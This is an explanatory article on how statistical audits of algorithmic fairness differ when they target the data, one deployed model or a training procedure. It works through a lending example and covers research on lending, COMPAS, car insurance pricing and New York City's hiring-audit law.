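# Data-level and model-level fairness inference: what an audit of one trained model can and cannot show about its data

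## Asking about a model and asking about its data

Fairness inference uses statistics to estimate, with a margin of error, how differently a decision process treats groups of people. Most of this work concerns predictive models. Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans and uses it to score new applicants. An auditor can compare the scores of two groups to find out whether the model treats them differently. The auditor could instead study the population of borrowers behind the past loans to find out whether it contains a disparity that any accurate model would learn. The answers can differ, so an auditor who has measured the model very precisely may still be badly wrong about the population.

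Asemota and Hooker (2025), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, use "data fairness" for the property of the population. Their example is a university that wants to know whether its admissions are unfair to some group. It can ask this even though admissions officers make the decisions by reading applications and there is no algorithm to audit. The 2026 revision, by Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, keeps the example and adds that an institution that often updates its models will want to know what its data source is likely to keep producing, whatever model it runs today. The revision also credits a 2023 review by Tang, Zhang and Zhang with making the same distinction between fairness in the process that generates data and fairness in predictions.

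American lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate in credit for about fifty years, and they already mix questions about a model with questions about its data. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders test their models. Many lenders compute something like an adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by another's, which concerns only the model. At one lawyer's institution, staff look up the historic default rates of, for example, Black and white borrowers and check whether the model's predictions would widen the difference. If they would not, the institution rates the model's fair lending risk as low. This test compares the model with the disparity in the records, so its value depends on how well the institution knows that disparity.

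### Terms

Write X for the features available to a decision-maker, such as income and payment history. G is a person's group, 0 or 1, and Y is the recorded outcome, also 0 or 1. In the lending case, let Y = 1 mean that the borrower repaid. The outcome probability, D(x), is the true chance that Y = 1 for people with features x:

D(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

D is a property of the population. Nobody observes it directly, and a model trained on X is an attempt to learn it.

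D does not take group as an input, so two applicants with the same features have the same D(x), even if such applicants repay more often in group 1 than in group 0. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of default to an online lender's risk variables, leaving out race and gender. The model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Even a model that had learned D(x) perfectly could make these errors, because the lender's variables may omit factors that are related to default and differ between groups. Coots and colleagues suggest that access to informal financial support may be one such factor, but they could not identify the cause.

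The parity gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores. At data level the scores are the true values of D:

parity gap = E[D(X) | G = 1] − E[D(X) | G = 0]

where E[ · | G = 1] means the average over everyone in group 1. For the parity gap of a model, put the model's score in place of D. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference taken only among people whose outcome was positive:

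equal opportunity gap = E[D(X) | Y = 1, G = 1] − E[D(X) | Y = 1, G = 0]

In lending, this compares borrowers who repaid with other borrowers who repaid. Many institutions turn scores into yes-or-no decisions using a cut-off, usually one half. A gap in those decisions is called a thresholded gap.

An estimand is the population quantity that an analyst wants to estimate. A model's parity gap is one estimand and the parity gap in D is another, even when both refer to the same applicants. To estimate either, analysts usually split their records into a training sample for fitting a model and a separate evaluation sample for measuring it. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, state the golden rule of splitting: records used for fitting or for development decisions cannot also be used to compute the reported result, because it would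 then come out too favourable.

The margin of error usually takes the form of a confidence interval. By Jerzy Neyman's definition, reproduced in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, a 95% interval comes from a procedure that has a 95% probability, in repeated sampling, of producing an interval that contains the true value. Coverage is how often the intervals actually contain it. Coverage can fall short of 95% because, according to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Neyman's guarantee holds only "in valid applications". The 95% describes the procedure, not any single interval. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists the belief that a given interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value among the most common misreadings.

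An interval's coverage can be judged only against a stated estimand, the quantity the interval should contain. A procedure with 95% coverage of a model's parity gap may have far lower coverage of the parity gap in D.

### Four kinds of borrower

An example simple enough to work out by hand follows one of the simulations by Rudoler and colleagues. Each applicant has two features, U and V, each either −1 or +1. U could stand for owning a home and V for a clean payment record. Across the whole population, each feature's two values are equally common, and U and V are independent. The applicants belong to two groups of equal size. U is +1 for 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, while V is independent of group.

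The chance of repayment is the logistic function of V + 0.6U, or 1 / (1 + e^−(V + 0.6U)), so V affects it more than U does. Among people with the same U and V, the groups repay equally often.

| U | V | V + 0.6U | D(x) | Share of group 1 | Share of group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.6 | 0.832 | 40% | 10% |
| −1 | +1 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 10% | 40% |
| +1 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.401 | 40% | 10% |
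| −1 | −1 | −1.6 | 0.168 | 10% | 40% |

The average of D in group 1 is 0.4 × 0.832 + 0.1 × 0.599 + 0.4 × 0.401 + 0.1 × 0.168, or about 0.570. The same sum with group 0's shares is about 0.430, so the data-level parity gap is about 0.140.

A shorter calculation gives the same number. Averaged over V, D is 0.617 for people with U = +1 and 0.383 for people with U = −1, a difference of 0.233. The groups differ by 60 percentage points in how often U is +1, and 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.140. The gap is thus the product of how much U matters for repayment and how much the groups differ in U, so it would be zero if either factor were zero.

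Since group makes no difference once U and V are known, 57% and 43% are also the groups' actual repayment rates in this example. In general, the gap in D differs from the raw gap in outcomes, because D includes only the part of the difference that runs through the recorded features.

Now suppose the bank builds its model on V alone. Applicants with V = +1 score 0.715, the average of 0.832 and 0.599, and applicants with V = −1 score 0.285. These scores are correct as predictions from V, since 71.5% of all applicants with V = +1 do repay. But the two values of V are equally common within each group, so each group's average score is 0.5 and the model's parity gap is exactly zero.

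If an auditor tests this model on 2,000 new applicants, half from each group, the 95% interval for its parity gap will be the estimate plus or minus about 0.019. With 200,000 applicants, it will be plus or minus about 0.002. As the sample grows, the interval closes in on zero and more firmly excludes the population's gap of 0.140. It has its full 95% coverage of the model's gap, so the audit is in error only if someone takes the result as a finding about the borrowers.

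Other measures behave differently in the same population.

| Measure | True D, using U and V | Model using V alone |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 0.140 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.109 | −0.026 |
| Thresholded parity gap, cut-off one half | 0 | 0 |

The equal opportunity gap in D is positive because group 1's repayers more often have U = +1. The gap is negative for the model that ignores U. Most of group 0 has U = −1, and people who repay despite having U = −1 are more likely to have V = +1. As a result, 75% of group 0's repayers have V = +1, compared with 69% of group 1's, so a model that uses only V scores group 0's repayers slightly higher on average. An auditor who reports "no disparity" for this model should specify which measure of disparity they used.

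The last row of the table has a simpler explanation. With a cut-off of one half, a bank that only approves or refuses applicants would approve everyone with V = +1 and refuse everyone else, whether it used D or the V-only model. A bank that sets interest rates by the score would charge the groups different average rates if it used D, but not if it used the V-only model.

A data-level disparity depends on the features recorded as well as the population. If the bank's records had never included U, then X would be V alone, D would take the values 0.715 and 0.285, and the data-level parity gap would itself be zero, although the repayment rates would still be 57% and 43%. A report of a data-level disparity is therefore incomplete unless it lists the features.

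### Three sources of uncertainty

So far the gaps have come straight from a known population. A real auditor has only samples, and error enters at three points.

The margin of plus or minus 0.019 above arises because the evaluation sample is finite. It shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluation records, so a hundred times as many records would give a tenth of the margin.

The training sample is also finite. Now suppose the bank uses both features and scores each applicant by the repayment rate among past borrowers with the same U and V. If it has 100 past borrowers for each of the four combinations of U and V, each observed rate will differ from D by a few points, and the resulting model will have its own parity gap. Over repeated training samples, these gaps average 0.140 with a standard deviation of about 0.026, so most of the models the bank could have trained have gaps between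 0.09 and 0.19. Testing one of them on 200,000 applicants measures that model's gap to within about 0.002 but does not narrow the spread between possible models.

Fitting several types of model to the same records does not remove this uncertainty. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) reports tests of four classifiers on US mortgage data, including a logistic regression, a tree ensemble and a neural network. The tests rejected fairness for all four, and the paper describes this result as consistent with systematic group differences embedded in the lending data. That interpretation is reasonable, and the agreement is evidence against one type of model having produced the disparity. But models trained on the same sample are all affected by the same chance variation in it, and although that variation may be small in a large dataset, the models' agreement does not measure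 it.

Training can also add randomness that the table of observed rates doesn't have. Many learning algorithms draw random numbers as they run, so a second run on the same records gives a different model. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists the order of the data, the initial weights and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) among the sources of this randomness. The order of the data seems to matter most for group fairness. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) found that it had a larger effect than the other sources, and traced the effect to less certain predictions for under-represented groups.

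Differences between training runs can be larger than the usual margin of error. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted the same speech recognition model six times with the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's random draws. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, the word error rate varied by up to 4.68 percentage points across the six runs. The 95% interval an auditor would have reported from a single run was 1.76 points wide.

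On a separate accent test set, Ginjala and colleagues increased the number of labelled recordings from 2,333 to 8,998. The evaluation interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, while the standard deviation across seeds barely changed, from 1.273 to 1.219. Six runs of one speech model are weak evidence for a general figure, and the effect weakened on most measures when the training data grew and became more varied. Still, the accent result strongly supports the narrower point that more evaluation data does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from training.

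The estimand determines which of these sources an auditor should count. Model-level inference estimates the disparity of one fixed trained model, and its margin of error reflects only the evaluation sample. This is correct because people are subject to the scores of the model that exists, so what a different training sample would have produced does not matter. Counting variation that does not exist also distorts the margin of error. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, examined audits of car insurance prices, where the algorithm always quotes the same price for the same profile but the standard formula treats part of the price as random noise. Correcting the formula changed standard errors by up to a factor of 2.6, in either direction.

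Even a fixed model's decisions depend on the rounding in the processor as well as on its weights. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, held the weights, records and cut-offs constant and changed only the arithmetic. With a coarser number format, 41 of the 204,204 decisions made by a 4-billion-parameter language model changed on one graphics chip and 39 on another, and no audit verdict changed under the tests chosen in advance. Running a larger model in a compressed 8-bit format had a bigger effect. When classifying people as employed or not, it selected 54% of them, compared with 45% for the uncompressed version, and the parity gap between the sexes fell from 0.057 to 0.042, to within the audit's tolerance of 0.05. The original gap was close enough to the tolerance for sampling error alone to put the verdict in doubt. The effect of arithmetic matters little for most audits,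 but strictly speaking, model-level inference is about the weights plus the arithmetic that runs them.

Procedure-level inference estimates the disparity to expect from a training method across the datasets and random seeds a developer might have used. Ferrer and colleagues draw the corresponding distinction for machine learning in general between a "system", which is already trained and will be used as it is, and a "method", which developers expect to apply again to other data. All three sources matter when evaluating a method.

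Data-level inference estimates a disparity defined on the population distribution D, so the estimand does not depend on any particular model, training sample or seed. Because D is unknown, the auditor has to fit an approximation to it, and the training sample and seed then introduce errors into the estimate. The auditor must correct these errors or show that they are negligible. Rudoler and colleagues use targeted learning, a way of correcting machine-learning estimates of population quantities, to do this.

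| | Estimand | Evaluation sample | Training sample | Randomness in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Gap of one trained model | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Procedure-level | Expected gap over retraining | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Data-level | Gap in D | Counts | Enters as error in the estimate of D | Enters as error in the estimate of D |

In the four-cell population, a bank can learn about its data by retraining its model many times and averaging the parity gaps if its method uses both features, since the average gap over training samples is then 0.140. This fails if the method always drops U, because every retrained model then has a parity gap of zero, whatever the training sample or seed.

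## The case for auditing the model that makes the decisions

The case for model-level inference is that the deployed model's decisions are the ones that affect applicants. When a bank refuses a loan, one trained model produced the score behind the refusal. Another training sample or random seed might have produced a model that approved the same applicant, but the bank isn't using that model. If the deployed model scores one group lower, members of that group bear the consequences, whether the disparity came from past borrowers, the training method or an unlucky sample. A lender could not answer their complaint by showing that, if it retrained a thousand times, its models would treat the groups equally on average.

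Counting those other models can also hide a disparity. Suppose an auditor measures a parity gap of 0.05 in a deployed model, with a margin of error of 0.02 from the evaluation sample, and the gaps of the models the bank could have trained have a standard deviation of 0.026, as in the four-cell example. An auditor who includes this variation in the margin will report 0.05 plus or minus about 0.055, and so cannot rule out a gap of zero, even though the evaluation data rule it out for the deployed model, the only one that makes decisions.

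Auditing the model also has a practical advantage. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, observe that independent auditors often have limited access to deployed models and must rely on queries. Such an auditor cannot retrain the model and may never see its training data, but can still measure the model's fairness gap.

### A difference in means

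Call the model f. The auditor runs it on an evaluation sample containing n₁ people from group 1 and n₀ from group 0, and computes:

estimated gap = (mean of f(X) in group 1) − (mean of f(X) in group 0)

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the scores within each group. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For the bank whose model used V alone, every score is 0.715 or 0.285, so s is about 0.215 in both groups. With 1,000 applicants from each group the standard error is 0.0096, which gives the margin of 0.019 in the earlier example.

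For yes-or-no decisions, s² is p(1 − p), where p is the group's approval rate. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the difference in approval rates follows a normal distribution in large samples. Its variance formula starts from a four-by-four matrix but reduces to the one above.

The standard error treats the applicants as random draws and f as a constant. This is valid if the evaluation records played no part in training. Given the training data, f is a fixed rule for turning features into scores, so the scores of new applicants are independent draws from one distribution. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, explicitly define all their targets conditionally on the training data. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, apply the same condition by resampling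 the evaluation records many times without refitting the model.

The guarantee therefore holds for any kind of model, accurate or not, and the auditor doesn't have to estimate D. But it requires the evaluation sample to resemble the people the model will score, so a gap measured precisely among last year's applicants may be wrong for this year's.

### Many groups at once

Auditors rarely stop at one comparison. A model can treat men and women alike on average, and Black and white applicants alike on average, while treating young Black men much worse. Each additional test for such intersections adds another chance of error. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a model with no disparities, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

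Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, provide bounds that hold for all the groups together. They define the disparity of a group S as

disparity(S) = E[L | S] − θ

where L is some measure of the model's output or error and θ is a target, often the average for everyone. The auditor needs only the model's predictions on held-out records.

The auditor computes the bounds with the bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the existing records. For each new sample, the auditor recomputes every group's disparity and records the largest amount by which any group's disparity exceeds its original value. Because these amounts come from the group with the largest excess in each sample, their 95th percentile is a large enough allowance for every group. The auditor subtracts it from each group's original estimate to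 get a lower bound.

This simple version works poorly when some groups are very small. The observed rate in a group of five people can be almost anything, so that group's error would dominate the maximum and inflate the allowance for every group. Cherian and Candès rescale the errors by group size before taking the maximum, which leaves large groups with bounds of roughly the usual width. As the sample grows, coverage converges to the chosen level, even for some infinite collections of groups, such as all possible age ranges. Coverage can fall below that level in smaller samples. In one simulation, bounds designed to hold simultaneously 90% of the time did so in 84% of trials with 100 records and 88% with 1,600.

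To flag a group, the auditor assumes before seeing the data that the group's disparity is within some tolerance, then looks for evidence that it isn't. To certify a group, the auditor starts from the opposite assumption and needs evidence that the disparity is within the tolerance. Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they limit the probability of issuing even one false certificate. For flags they limit only the expected proportion that are false, which lets the auditor find more real disparities.

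They tried both on COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Using records of 6,781 people, they searched for groups whose false positive rate (the share labelled high-risk among people who did not reoffend) was more than five percentage points above average. They held the expected proportion of false flags to 10%. Earlier work had found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. The new audit flagged nearly every group under 25, so youth seems to matter as well as race.

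The developer had defended COMPAS by pointing out that a different measure, the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend, did not differ significantly by race. Cherian and Candès found, at 90% confidence, that this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. A high-risk label was therefore, if anything, slightly more often correct for Black defendants, even though Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to receive one than white defendants who did not reoffend.

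The method in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is faster than the bootstrap and, in the paper's simulations, has better coverage. But it certifies a model as fair whenever the confidence interval for the disparity contains zero. If a model approves 12 of 20 people in one group and 8 of 20 in another, the difference is 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 30, so the model passes. An unfair model is therefore more likely to be certified when the auditor tests fewer people.

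*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as a question of burden of proof. An "optimist" presumes a model fair until the data show otherwise, while a "pessimist" presumes it unfair. The optimist's presumption makes it easier for models that serve small groups badly to pass. Small groups are common, since even a modest list of attributes, including nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, gives 2,592 intersections. The paper also rejects an earlier proposal to multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, that rule would give essentially no protection to any group that makes up less than 1% of the population.

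Ferrara and colleagues calculate when a group is too small for the test to detect a disadvantage. They use the normal approximation when the counts of approvals and refusals, inside and outside the group, are all at least 30. Below that they switch to a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating all possible approval rates as equally likely and then simulates the rates that fit the counts. If a model refuses 30% of people overall, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of ten only when at least six are refused. If the model refuses half of people overall, at least nine of the ten must be refused. If it refuses 90%, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if the model refuses every member. For a group that small, a result of "no significant violation" gives no information about how the model treats the group. Fan and Wang recommend collecting more data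 in such cases, as a separate option from mitigating, monitoring and taking no action.

Some auditors condense many groups into one number, such as the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the summaries then in use were biased upward, because chance variation makes groups look more different than they are. For the variance between groups, the size of the bias is known exactly:

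expected variance of observed rates = true variance + average sampling variance

If a model is right 80% of the time in each of 100 groups of 50 people, the true variance in accuracy between groups is zero, but the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The observed accuracies will therefore have a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points.

An ordinary bootstrap makes this worse because each resample adds a second layer of noise. In 1,000 simulations of the case above, 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance. Subtracting one layer of noise left coverage at zero, while subtracting both raised it to 99.7%. When equally sized groups really differed, subtracting both gave 94.9% coverage. Lum and colleagues then examined a model that predicts income from US census records. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in the true positive rate across racial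 groups and across age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. Treating the model as fixed determines which uncertainty an auditor should measure, but the auditor can still estimate it incorrectly.

### When outcomes are scarce

Measuring a parity gap requires only scores and group membership, but measuring an equal opportunity gap also requires outcomes, which can take a lot of work to label. In medicine, labelling one hospital discharge summary can take up to ten minutes and often needs several clinicians. An auditor may therefore have a few hundred labelled records and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones.

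Gao and Gronsbell use both labelled and unlabelled records. Within each group, they fit a regression on the labelled records that predicts the outcome from the model's score and other recorded facts, such as age and type of insurance. They then predict outcomes for the unlabelled records and compute the gap from those predictions. The estimate converges on the true gap even if the regression is wrong, as long as its inputs include a constant, the model's score and the model's yes-or-no decision, because its errors then cancel in the averages used to compute the gap.

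An older method lacks this protection because it assumes a specific mathematical relation between scores and outcomes. In a simulation that violated the assumption, only about 70% of the method's 95% intervals contained the true gap with 400 labelled records. With 1,000 records, fewer than 40% did, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value.

In a real audit, Gao and Gronsbell examined a model that identifies depression from discharge summaries, using 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. They found no significant difference between white and non-white patients in the true or false positive rate. Using the unlabelled records cut the variance of the estimates by at least 43.5%, which made the audit as precise as one with many more labels. Even so, failing to find a significant difference does not prove that there is none. The method also requires the labelled patients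 to be a random sample of all the patients. If doctors had labelled the cases they found most interesting, the auditor would need a further correction.

### Thirty-four car insurers

Audits of insurance prices usually involve a regression, because insurers have legitimate reasons to charge some drivers more than others. The auditor fits something like

price = a + b × (minority area) + c × (risk) + residual

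and asks whether b differs from zero. In most uses of regression, the residual stands for chance: two people with identical features can have different outcomes. In the car insurance audits that Huang and Hooker examined, where identical profiles always get identical prices, the residual is just the part of the insurer's formula that the auditor's simpler equation misses, such as a surcharge for certain territories.

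The only remaining randomness is in which profiles the auditor sampled. The textbook standard error assumes that residuals are equally variable everywhere, which is unlikely if insurers price minority areas in a more complicated way. Huang and Hooker instead use a "sandwich" estimator, which uses each profile's own squared residual. Across 34 Illinois car insurers, the corrected standard error for b ranged from 0.685 to 1.775 times the textbook one. The ratio between these extremes is the factor of 2.6 in their headline result. No single safety margin would correct the textbook figure, because it is too small for some insurers and too large for others.

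A second error, in the test for proxy discrimination, has larger effects. An insurer that never uses race may still use a variable that stands in for it. To detect this, the auditor fits the regression once without the minority indicator and once with it, then compares the two coefficients on the suspect variable. Call them c and c′. If the coefficient shifts when the indicator enters, the variable was carrying some of the influence of race. The variance of the shift is

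Var(c − c′) = Var(c) + Var(c′) − 2 Cov(c, c′)

The two regressions use the same prices for the same places, so a sample that happens to raise c raises c′ by almost the same amount, and the difference between them barely changes. Standard practice treats the regressions as independent and drops the covariance term. Restoring it made the standard error of the shift 92% smaller on average. If c and c′ were equally variable, that reduction would imply a correlation between them of about 0.99.

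Huang and Hooker tested "state risk", the average insurance loss in each zip code, as the possible proxy. Their rule flags an insurer if the shift is statistically significant, with a z-score above 1.645, and also exceeds 10% of the original coefficient. The standard formula found no significant shifts and flagged nobody. The corrected formula found significant shifts at all 34 insurers, 16 of which were above the 10% threshold. These four show the pattern:

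| Insurer | Shift | z-score, standard formula | z-score, corrected | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers Automobile | 22.2% | 1.07 | 12.59 | Yes |
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | 12.5% | 1.34 | 15.73 | Yes |
| Geico Indemnity | 10.2% | 0.58 | 7.09 | Yes |
| Garrison Property & Casualty | 7.8% | 0.32 | 4.00 | No |

The count of 34 is more reliable than the count of 16, which depends on a 10% threshold that Huang and Hooker chose themselves. Their rule compares the estimated shift with that threshold without allowing for error in the estimate. Geico Indemnity's z-score implies a standard error of roughly 1.4 percentage points, so its shift of 10.2% is indistinguishable from one just below the threshold.

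They also tested whether prices differed between areas of similar risk. Here the insurer had to show that the disparity was small, as in Cherian and Candès's certificates. To pass, an insurer needed a 90% interval for the price ratio that lay within set limits and a gap under $18.51 a year, or 5% of the average premium. If the interval was too wide to decide either way, the verdict would have been "insufficient information". All 34 insurers failed. After adjusting for risk and for location in Chicago, premiums in mostly minority zip codes were $34 to $158 a year higher. Garrison, at the low end of that range, met the ratio limit and failed only on the dollar gap. These gaps were significant under either error formula, so the corrected standard errors changed the verdicts only in the proxy test.

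The data do not support conclusions about individual insurers. Every quote was for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry. A zip code counted as minority if at least half its residents were non-white in the census, and 104 of the 923 qualified. The risk figures for each zip code combined all insurers' losses from 2012 to 2014, and Huang and Hooker applied them to 2017 prices. The insurance industry objected that such figures only roughly match any one company's own assessment of risk. Factors missing from the regression might explain part of the gaps.

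The statistical point still holds. The prices were identical under both formulas, and the insurers appeared not to discriminate only because the standard formula included variation that cancels out of the comparison. An auditor who widens a deployed model's margin of error to allow for retraining makes a similar mistake. In a test for discrimination, a wider margin favours the company, although auditors often regard it as the cautious choice.

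### Rules that test outputs

Huang and Hooker drew their two tests from insurance regulation. They say Colorado and New York State now require firms to show that their pricing systems do not discriminate. But the Colorado test comes from a 2023 draft regulation on life insurance underwriting, which Huang and Hooker still called a draft in May 2026, and they extended it to car insurance themselves. New York's Department of Financial Services issued its document in 2024. According to Huang and Hooker, both states specify statistics to compute from a system's outputs without naming the kind of fairness those statistics measure.

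Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, employers may not use an automated tool to evaluate job applicants unless an independent auditor has examined it, and they must give notice that they use the tool and publish a summary of the audit (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, 2024, *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand...*). The law measures disparate impact, which is the lenders' adverse impact ratio calculated with selection rates instead of approval rates, so this measure too concerns only the model.

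The law remains in force, but the city has enforced it weakly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), WilmerHale told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

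Better enforcement would not change what the audits measure. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. Auditing each role separately, with bounds like those of Cherian and Candès, might catch some of these cases.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues raise a problem that dividing applicants into finer groups cannot solve. An employer that hires 50 of its 100 male applicants and one of its two female applicants has a disparate impact ratio of exactly 1. Part of the problem is sample size, because a process that hires half of all female applicants would still reject both of two women one time in four. But even an audit of thousands of decisions would not show why so few women had applied.

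## The case for assessing the training procedure

A bank that retrains its credit model every quarter may replace a model before anyone has finished auditing it. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, point out that a comprehensive audit can take several months. In that time the owner may have gathered enough new data to need a more flexible model, or market conditions may have changed. A precise disparity figure for last quarter's model is then of little use. The method (the learning algorithm, the features and the amount of training data) outlasts any one model, and procedure-level inference estimates the disparity to expect from it.

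The four kinds of borrower show why one audit may not reveal it. Suppose the bank scores applicants by the repayment rate among past borrowers with the same U and V, and approves those who score above one half. With the true repayment rates under D, this rule approves exactly the applicants with V = +1 and leaves no thresholded parity gap. But if the bank has only 25 past borrowers of each kind, it can make mistakes. Applicants with U = +1 and V = −1 have a 0.401 chance of repaying, yet about 16% of the time more than half of the 25 past borrowers of that kind will have repaid, so the bank will approve all such applicants. They make up 40% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. The opposite mistake, refusing everyone with U = −1 and V = +1, is equally likely and falls mostly on group 0.

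About 71% of the models this bank could train make neither mistake and have a gap of zero. The rest have gaps of 0.3 or 0.6, always in favour of group 1, so the average gap over training samples is about 0.09. An auditor who tests one model will probably find no disparity, although the bank's method regularly produces one. With 101 past borrowers of each kind, the average gap falls to about 0.01.

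### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, gave this position an early formal statement. By "discrimination" they mean a difference between groups in prediction error, which is not the same as a difference in scores. Write f_T for the model that an algorithm learns from a training set T, and error_a for its error on group a, such as its squared error or its false negative rate (the share of positive cases it misses). Then

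expected discrimination level = | E_T[ error₀(f_T) − error₁(f_T) ] |

where the average runs over training sets of a fixed size. The absolute value is outside the average, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. A method that treats group 0 worse in half its runs and group 1 equally badly in the other half has a level of zero.

For squared error, each group's expected error is the sum of noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that remains when every prediction is the best the features allow, because people with the same features can have different outcomes. Bias is the squared distance between that best prediction and the method's average prediction over training sets. Variance measures how far the predictions from single training sets scatter around their average. The expected discrimination level is therefore

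| (noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁) |

Each difference has a different remedy. If bias differs, the model class is too rigid to fit one of the groups, as when a straight line fits a curve well only where the other group's data are concentrated. The developer should try another model class. A difference in variance often means that one group has too few training records for a flexible model, and collecting more records from that group should help. If noise differs, the features predict one group's outcomes better than the other's, and the developer needs to measure additional features.

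Noise is a property of the population, but it measures how unpredictable outcomes are, not how high they are. Across the four kinds of borrower, it averages 0.190 in both groups. Dropping U from the model adds a bias of 0.014 in both groups. The expected discrimination level, measured by squared error, is zero with or without U, even though the parity gap in D is 0.140.

For error rates on yes-or-no decisions, even the noise term depends partly on the algorithm. Suppose 70% of people with certain features repay, so the best decision is to approve them, and 80% of training sets lead to that decision. The expected error rate is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Chen and colleagues' formula splits this into a variance of 0.20 and a noise term of 0.18. The noise term is smaller than the unavoidable error of 0.30 because the formula multiplies that error by a weight that depends on how often the trained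 models agree with the best decision.

Their Proposition 1 states that if noise differs between the groups, no model can have an expected discrimination level of zero unless it uses additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. The proof takes two steps. For the level to be zero, the other terms must exactly offset the difference in noise:

noise₁ − noise₀ = (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)

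The best possible model has no bias and no variance, so the right-hand side is zero, while the left-hand side is not.

Suppose the best decisions a lender can make from its records are wrong for 10% of group 1 and 30% of group 0. It cannot do better for group 0 with those records, so it can equalise the error rates only by making more mistakes about group 1. Chen and colleagues argue that most methods for making models fairer accept this trade. They think it is justified only when the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure more features. They consider it unethical in medicine to equalise error rates by randomising some predictions.

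The proposition is sound, but applying it requires estimating the noise. An analyst can estimate variance by resampling the training data. Noise is much harder to estimate when there are many features, and no estimator of it is guaranteed to converge at a known rate without assumptions about the distribution.

### Income, book reviews and intensive care

Chen and colleagues tried the decomposition on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records of 32,561 people and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on 105 features that excluded gender. On a single split of the data, the model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, though the margins of error overlapped. It also wrongly labelled 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners, compared with 3.3% of lower-earning women.

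They then retrained on samples of increasing size and averaged the results over 50 trials, always keeping at least 20% of the records for testing. Between 1,000 and 10,000 training records, the gap in false negative rates fell by 40%. To project beyond the data they had, they fitted a learning curve to the error rates:

error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the training sample size n grows. The limit, δ, contains the noise and any bias that more data would not remove. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives an estimated gap of about 0.04 for false negatives and 0.08 for false positives. The false positive gap on the single split was already 0.078, so more records of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

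Better features might help. One estimate put the noise between 0.10 and 0.19 for men and between 0.04 and 0.07 for women. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men, a much larger difference than in other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggest using finer job categories, since the existing features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women.

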